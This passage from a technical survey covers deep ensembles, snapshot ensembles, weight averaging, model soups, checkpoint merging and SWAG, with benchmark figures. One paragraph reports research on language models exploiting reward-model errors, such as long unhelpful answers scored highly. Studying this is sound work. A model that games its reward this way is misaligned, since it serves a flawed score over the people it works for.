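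Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in reading disagreement as lack of knowledge and the members' own uncertainty as noise in the data. They also show that exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on OOD data after a similar control, so the members of a deep ensemble do not behave like draws from the true Bayesian distribution. However, their OOD images came from new collections or had added corruptions such as blur, and they belonged to the same classes as the training images. The experiment therefore does not show whether disagreement gives extra help with entirely new classes, such as those in *probly*'s far-OOD test.

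Active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people label next, also tests whether disagreement measures a lack of knowledge. If it does, labelling the examples with the most disagreement should help most. In *probly*, this worked on a dataset of handwritten letters, but on a synthetic dataset the ensemble's average accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 87.5% for a single network that chose at random. On CIFAR-10, choosing by disagreement or by total uncertainty gave the same accuracy, 84.3%. The benchmark attributes the ensemble's lead there mainly to better predictions, since ensembles already did well when examples were chosen at random.

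### Matching an ensemble with one larger network

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity also holds for the Brier score, so an ensemble improves most on its members for the images where they disagree most. Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network also improves most on those images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer image networks, with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, and measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 on each image.

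The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer test set collected in the same way. The improvements from two equally good ensembles would be about as similar. Disagreement among small networks therefore seems to indicate which predictions a larger network would improve, which is useful but not specific to ensembles.

Abe and colleagues also examined robustness, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Among single networks, in-distribution accuracy closely predicts accuracy on a given OOD set, so plotting OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy puts the networks near a line. The ensembles fell on the same line, whereas an ensemble with extra robustness would lie above it. Lines fitted separately to ensembles and single networks had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The result was the same for NLL and Brier score, and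 for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

Abe and colleagues' finding is compatible with the lead that ensembles had in Ovadia and colleagues' shift tests. Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensembles beat their own members, but they claim that a single network with equally good in-distribution performance does as well as an ensemble under shift. Ovadia and colleagues' double-width network may not have matched the ensemble in-distribution.

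Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy, so the choice between the two may depend on how much computation is available for training and prediction. They limit their conclusions to neural networks, which can usually fit their whole training set, and do not extend them to ensembles of decision trees.

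### A theorem about infinite ensembles

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this equivalence for a simpler model, the random-feature regressor, which is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights keep their random starting values. The hidden units compute fixed features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine these features into a prediction. A regressor is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

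The theorem states that an infinite ensemble of overparameterised random-feature regressors makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide regressor. For any input x, the average of the members' predictions h(x) over all random draws of the features equals the infinitely wide regressor's prediction h∞(x). For example, if h∞(x) is 5, three members might predict 4.6, 5.1 and 5.3. Averaging infinitely many members removes the random deviations from 5, but the ensemble still predicts 5 if the true value is 7.

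Since the members' mean is h∞(x), their variance equals the average of (h(x) − h∞(x))². The variance therefore measures how much a member's prediction would change with unlimited capacity, which matches what Abe and colleagues found in real networks. It does not necessarily measure how far the prediction is from the truth.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every member has more features than there are training examples, and all members train on the same examples.
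- Training has no ridge penalty, meaning no added cost for large weights.
- The features rarely take extreme values.
- The matrix of feature values for the training examples has full rank. This excludes exact rectified linear units but allows arbitrarily close approximations to them.

Dern and colleagues also varied some of these conditions. With a small ridge penalty, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide regressor grows at most in proportion to the penalty. With a finite number of features, an ensemble behaves much like a single regressor that has all its members' features. In tests on Californian house prices, ensembles of small neural networks had similar errors to single networks of the same total size. But when each member has fewer features than there are training examples, averaging acts much like a ridge penalty, and the ensemble can differ substantially from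 a wide regressor.

The variance among members measures uncertainty in the usual Bayesian sense in one case, when the features follow a normal distribution. It is then proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model whose uncertainty depends on where an input lies relative to the training data. With rectified linear features, the two differed considerably in Dern and colleagues' experiments.

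### When several smaller models did better

Ensembles had a clear advantage in experiments with language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. They trained models on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured loss as the average NLL per token on new text. With ordinary settings, larger models eventually overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) did worse than one with 600 million.

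Much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, fixed this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Loss then fell steadily with size, and Kim and colleagues fitted it with the formula

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term disappears, so the estimated limit is 3.43. They fitted similar curves to ensembles with more and more members:

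| What grows without limit | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
| Number of such members, with training tuned for ensembling | 3.27 |
| Both the number and the size of members | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter members was already below 3.43. Member size still mattered, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter members would stay above 3.43. Large ensembles worked best with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model. These settings make each member overfit more, but averaging can remove the part of that overfitting that differs between members.

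The advantage also appeared when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing language model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks, while a single version trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings averaged 39.2%.

Distillation can avoid the need to run every member of an ensemble for each prediction. It trains one network, the student, to imitate another model, the teacher. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with only one network to run. They still had to train all eight ensemble members first, and users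 can't measure disagreement between members when they have only the student.

The student's loss was also below the estimated limit that single models approach as they grow. A 300-million-parameter network can therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training seems to find at any size. This suggests that the ensemble's advantage comes partly from how networks learn, not just from their capacity.

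Kim and colleagues' results need not conflict with the theorem. The theorem covers training with little or no penalty on large weights, whereas their single models needed strong weight decay. Random-feature regressors also keep their features fixed, while language models learn theirs. Kim and colleagues cite a theory in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, but separately trained members learn different ones, so their average uses more of them. If this happens in language models, widening one network would not have the same effect as averaging several.

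The limits are also extrapolated from four model sizes and at most a handful of ensemble members. Repeating the single-model fit with three random seeds changed the estimated limit by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 gap between 3.43 and 3.34. This supports the result within the range tested, but much larger single models might depart from the fitted curve. The three explanations are inferred from differences between the studies, and neither study tests which matters most.

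### Shrinking disagreement and shared errors

If wide networks approach the same predictor, as in the theorem, they should disagree less as they get wider. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrated this first with groups of networks, averaging the predictions within each group. The disagreement between groups fell towards zero as the groups grew. With 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger groups were also slightly worse at detecting images of house numbers as out-of-distribution.

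Kirsch then varied the width of individual networks trained on handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. AUROC for telling digits from images of clothing still rose slightly with width, so the ranking of inputs remained useful. A fixed cut-off would be less reliable, because a level of disagreement that signals an unfamiliar input among small networks might rarely occur among large ones.

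Low disagreement is especially risky when optimization favours the members' mistakes. This happens when developers train a language model with a reward model, a network that scores the language model's answers. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong. Averaging several reward models should help, since an answer that one model mistakenly scores highly may score lower on the others.

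In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced this exploitation but did not end it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage of training, on general text) than when they shared pretraining and differed only in later training. But even separately pretrained members made some of the same errors, which correspond to the covariance term in the bagging formula. For example, if every member overrates long answers, a long and unhelpful answer gets a high average score with little disagreement.

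## Snapshot ensembles and weight averaging

Snapshot ensembles take all their members from one training run instead of training each one separately. Weight averaging merges several sets of weights into a single network, so it also avoids running every member for each prediction. Both use checkpoints that training would otherwise discard, and how well each works depends on how far apart those checkpoints are.

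### Snapshot ensembles

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training usually begins with a high rate, which keeps the weights moving, and lowers it later so that they settle at a point of low loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, repeat this several times within one run:

1. Divide the planned training into equal cycles. A run of 300 epochs (passes through the training data) might have six cycles of 50.
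2. Start each cycle at a high learning rate and lower it almost to zero.
3. Save a checkpoint, the snapshot, at the end of the cycle.
4. Raise the rate abruptly, which pushes the weights away from the point where they settled, and continue training from there.
5. At test time, run each input through the last few snapshots and average their probabilities.

Within a cycle of L steps, the learning rate at step s is (α₀/2)(cos(πs/L) + 1), where α₀ is the starting rate. With α₀ = 0.2, the rate falls to 0.1 halfway through the cycle and almost 0 at the end.

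The table gives error rates for four image networks with that starting rate. The single network and the snapshot ensemble in each row trained for the same number of epochs.

| Network | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, snapshots | CIFAR-100, single | CIFAR-100, snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.52% | 5.32% | 28.02% | 24.19% |
| Wide-ResNet-32 | 5.43% | 4.73% | 23.55% | 21.56% |
| DenseNet-40 | 5.24% | 4.84% | 24.42% | 21.93% |
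| DenseNet-100 | 3.74% | 3.44% | 19.25% | 17.41% |

Two controls on DenseNet-100 help explain the gain on CIFAR-100. Averaging checkpoints from an ordinary run without restarts gave an error of 19.30%, no better than the single network. Starting each cycle from new random weights gave 18.38%, probably because 50 epochs are too few to train a large network from scratch. Snapshots keep the earlier training and still differ enough for averaging to help. Cycles can also be too short, as on ImageNet, where two cycles lowered a ResNet-50's error from 24.01% to 23.33% but three cycles of 30 epochs lowered it only to 23.96%.

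Independently trained networks remain better ensemble members than snapshots. On CIFAR-100, a snapshot ensemble of DenseNet-40s was about as accurate as two fully trained networks, and an independent ensemble with the same number of members made fewer errors. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that checkpoints from one run disagree much less than separate runs do. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) also describes a trade-off within a run, where snapshots become more accurate but less varied as training proceeds. Each snapshot also takes up memory and adds a forward pass to every prediction.

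### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, average the checkpoints' weights instead of their predictions. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), typically begins with about 75% of an ordinary training run. It then holds the learning rate constant at a fairly high value, or cycles it, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions. After each epoch, or at the low point of each cycle, it adds the current weights w to a running average:

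w_SWA ← (n × w_SWA + w)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of checkpoints already in the average. If a weight is 2 at the first checkpoint and 4 at the second, its average is 3. A value of 6 at the third checkpoint raises the average to (2 × 3 + 6)/3 = 4. The method needs only one extra copy of the weights during training, and only the average needs to be kept afterwards.

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's values using a mean and a standard deviation recorded during training. These statistics were measured with the weights used in training rather than the averaged weights, so SWA makes a final pass through the training data to measure them again.

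The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. The last column is for fast geometric ensembling (FGE), a relative of snapshot ensembles that uses shorter cycles and averages the predictions of 6 to 12 networks.

| Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same epochs | SWA, 1.5 times the epochs | FGE, same epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% | 74.26% |
| ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% | 79.84% |
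| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% | 82.27% |

A single network produced by stochastic weight averaging (SWA) roughly matched an ensemble when given 50% more training. On CIFAR-10, SWA gained about 0.3 percentage points over baseline networks trained for the same number of epochs. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA improved three pretrained networks by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but that comparison is weaker because the baseline networks did not get ten extra epochs.

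Weight averaging can produce an accurate model from checkpoints that are much less accurate. In one run, Izmailov and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 for all 300 epochs. The individual checkpoints were only about 65% accurate, but averaging the weights of those from epoch 140 onwards gave a model that was 81.7% accurate.

### Why averaging nearby weights works

When weights change only slightly, a network's prediction changes almost in proportion. Write w̄ for the average weights and Δᵢ for the difference between checkpoint i and that average. Then

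f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + g·Δᵢ

where g is the slope of the prediction at w̄. The differences Δᵢ add up to zero, so averaging the predictions cancels the slope terms and leaves f(w̄), the prediction of the averaged network. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the distance between checkpoints, while the disagreement between them is proportional to the distance itself.

A toy model with one weight and the prediction f(w) = w² makes the difference visible:

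| Weights | Predictions | Average prediction | Prediction at the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 3.61 and 4.41 | 4.01 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 9 | 5 | 4 |

Moving the weights ten times further apart increases the disagreement tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, but increases the error of weight averaging a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

Izmailov and colleagues tested how closely the weight-averaged network approximates the FGE ensemble, using a ResNet-164. The two gave the same label to 95.3% of the test images, while consecutive FGE checkpoints agreed on at most 87.3%.

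Izmailov and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation for the better accuracy. Ordinary training tended to stop near the edge of a wide region of low training loss, while the averaged weights lay nearer the middle. The averaged model had slightly higher training loss but made fewer errors on new images. The low-loss region for new data is slightly shifted from the one for training data, so a central point is more likely to lie inside both. Whether width explains generalisation is disputed, and they cite an argument that no existing definition of sharpness can explain it alone.

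### When weight averaging fails

The calculation above says nothing about networks that are far apart, and even two networks that make identical predictions can have a useless average. Consider a network with two hidden rectified linear units that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

Suppose a ReLU network has one input, two hidden units and no biases. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. A second network has the same units in the opposite order. Both networks output x for every input x, so averaging their predictions also gives x. But averaging their weights pairs each 1 with a −1, which sets every weight to zero and makes the output 0.

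The loss between the two networks rises and falls. For an input of 4, these are the outputs along the straight line from one set of weights to the other:

| Position on the line | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 4 | 0 |
| One quarter | 1 | 9 |
| Halfway (the average) | 0 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 9 |
| Second network | 4 | 0 |

The two networks lie in different loss basins (regions of low training loss), with a ridge of high loss between them. The average of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them, so weight averaging needs low loss along that line. Curved low-loss paths can join separately trained networks, but they don't help because the average does not lie on them.

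Weight averaging can fail just as completely in real networks. Kim and colleagues found that averaging the weights of separately pre-trained language models gave near-random results on downstream tasks. In earlier work on ImageNet, even two networks that started from the same random weights had an average no better than chance when they saw the data in different orders. When the two also shared the first part of their training, averaging did not lower accuracy.

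Snapshots are usually poor candidates for weight averaging. Huang and colleagues measured the error on the lines between the final snapshot and the earlier ones, and concluded that most lay in different minima. The restarts that tend to cause this separation also make snapshots useful for prediction averaging.

### Model soups

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on data for a particular task. Developers often fine-tune many versions with different settings and keep only the best. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead average the weights of several versions. These versions often stay in the same basin of the loss surface because they all start from the same pretrained weights.

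A uniform soup averages the weights of every version. A greedy soup adds versions one at a time, from most to least accurate on held-out data, and keeps each one only if the soup's accuracy on that data does not fall. The greedy soup's held-out accuracy therefore cannot be lower than that of the best single version.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, for ImageNet. They also tested the fine-tuned networks on five shifted datasets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions. The ensembles in the table average the networks' scores before the softmax.

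| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all versions | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup used five versions and came within 0.2 points of the full ensemble on both ImageNet and shifted data, although the ensemble ran 72 networks on every image. The greedy ensemble was the most accurate on ImageNet but less accurate than both soups on shifted data. The uniform soup was less accurate than the best single version on ImageNet because it included versions fine-tuned at high learning rates. Those versions can end up in other basins, and the greedy procedure leaves them out.

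The method also helped a much stronger network, ViT-G. A greedy soup of 14 of its 58 versions reached 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% on the shifted data. The version with the best held-out accuracy reached 90.72% and 84.38%, and a greedy ensemble reached 90.93% and 84.33%. On four text-classification tasks, the soups' gains ranged from zero to 1.4 points.

### Merging checkpoints of language models

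Developers of large language models average weights at the end of pre-training, a practice they call checkpoint merging. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model whose released base version is a weighted average of its last six checkpoints, with later checkpoints given more weight. The checkpoints were about 1.6 billion tokens apart and spanned roughly 8 billion of the 8.2 trillion tokens in pre-training. According to SK Telecom, the merged model was consistently stronger than any of the six.

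Merging doesn't always help this much. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, tried 22 merges and found no decisive gain, so they kept an unmerged checkpoint. The learning rate may explain the difference. Their checkpoint came from a long stretch of training at one hundredth of the peak rate, while A.X K2 finished at one tenth of its peak. Smaller steps leave less random movement for averaging to remove, though neither team tested this.

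Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, found evidence that training bounced from one side of a valley in the loss to the other in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The point halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints had a lower loss than either checkpoint. The loss fell steadily between successive merged models. These models also advanced in almost a straight line, and extending that line a little further lowered the loss again without more training.

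The evidence slightly favours weighting checkpoints equally. Zhou and colleagues found that an equal average of eight checkpoints had a lower validation loss than two exponential averages, which at each checkpoint multiply the old average by 0.9 or 0.8 and add the newest weights multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. But by that formula, the weights in the exponential averages are on average nine and four checkpoints old, compared with 3.5 for the equal average. The test therefore doesn't show that an equal average is better than a short one that favours recent checkpoints, such as A.X K2's. In Droste and colleagues' trials, an equal average of 13 checkpoints ranked first, with one weighted towards later checkpoints almost tied. How the checkpoints are weighted seems to matter less than whether they still contain noise to average out.

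Merging checkpoints can also make a language model's progress easier to measure. Benchmark scores can jump up and down between checkpoints, which makes it hard to compare training methods partway through a run. *MaP* (2025) reports that merging four to eight checkpoints, saved 12.5 billion tokens apart, made scores considerably steadier on most benchmarks.

### Recovering a measure of uncertainty

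Averaging weights produces a single network, so there are no members whose disagreement could indicate an unreliable prediction. It can also lose an ensemble's gain in calibration. Wortsman and colleagues compared a soup and an ensemble of the same 20 fine-tuned networks, and only the ensemble substantially improved calibration.

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, restore some disagreement between models with a method called SWAG (SWA-Gaussian). It treats the checkpoints of an SWA run as draws from a normal distribution centred on the average weights. The spread of this distribution combines an estimate of how much each weight varied on its own with an estimate of how the weights moved together over the last few epochs. SWAG then draws new sets of weights, usually 30, recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics for each,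 and averages their predictions.

For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, the NLL (lower is better) was as follows:

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.947 |
| SWA | 1 | 0.737 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1 | 0.677 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.660 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 3 | 0.692 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 0.648 |
| Ensemble of three SWAG models | 3 | 0.618 |

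With only one training run, SWAG beat an ensemble of three independently trained networks and came close to an ensemble of five. But almost three quarters of its improvement over the single network came from weight averaging alone, and most of the rest came from temperature scaling. SWAG also needs more computation for prediction, with 30 runs per input compared with five for the larger ensemble. It therefore suits cases where training time is scarce and predictions can be slow or run in parallel.

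SWAG's advantage over temperature scaling was clearer when the test data differed from the training data. Maddox and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL-10, which has similar classes but photographs from another source. The calibration error was 0.156 for the ordinary network, 0.137 for SWA with temperature scaling and 0.102 for SWAG. SWAG's confidence was still about ten percentage points away from its accuracy.

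The results on unfamiliar classes are less encouraging. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and measured how much the distribution of prediction entropy differed between those classes and the other five, with a larger value meaning clearer separation. SWAG scored 3.31, barely above the ordinary network's 3.14, while MC dropout scored 3.04 and SWA 1.68. This was one small experiment, but it suggests that averaging weights can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect even when it improves accuracy. SWAG's samples also lack the variety of separately trained networks because they all surround one solution.

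### Ensembles of averaged networks

The two kinds of averaging can be combined by averaging the weights within each training run and the predictions across runs. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ensemble of Averages* on five image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on all but one of a collection's domains and tested them on the one left out. Each network started from pretrained weights, and a running average of its weights began soon after training did. Each ensemble had six members, trained with different random seeds and settings.

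| Pretrained network | Single | Ensemble | Averaged weights | Ensemble of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 67.7% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 70.6% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

These are average accuracies over the five collections. One weight-averaged network did about as well as an ordinary ensemble, or slightly better, while running one network per prediction instead of six. Combining the methods added another 1.0 to 1.5 points, so separate training runs still provided a benefit that averaging within one run did not. The benchmark measured accuracy, not calibration, so it doesn't show whether disagreement among averaged networks is a better warning sign.

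Weight averaging also made it easier to choose when to stop training. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data from the familiar domains, which helps only if that accuracy rises and falls with accuracy on the new domain. Arpit and colleagues measured this relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both accuracies rank the checkpoints in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. On wildlife photographs from four camera locations, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary networks and between 0.52 and 0.90 for averaged ones. For ensembles, averaging each member's weights raised the correlation at three locations but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.38 at the fourth.
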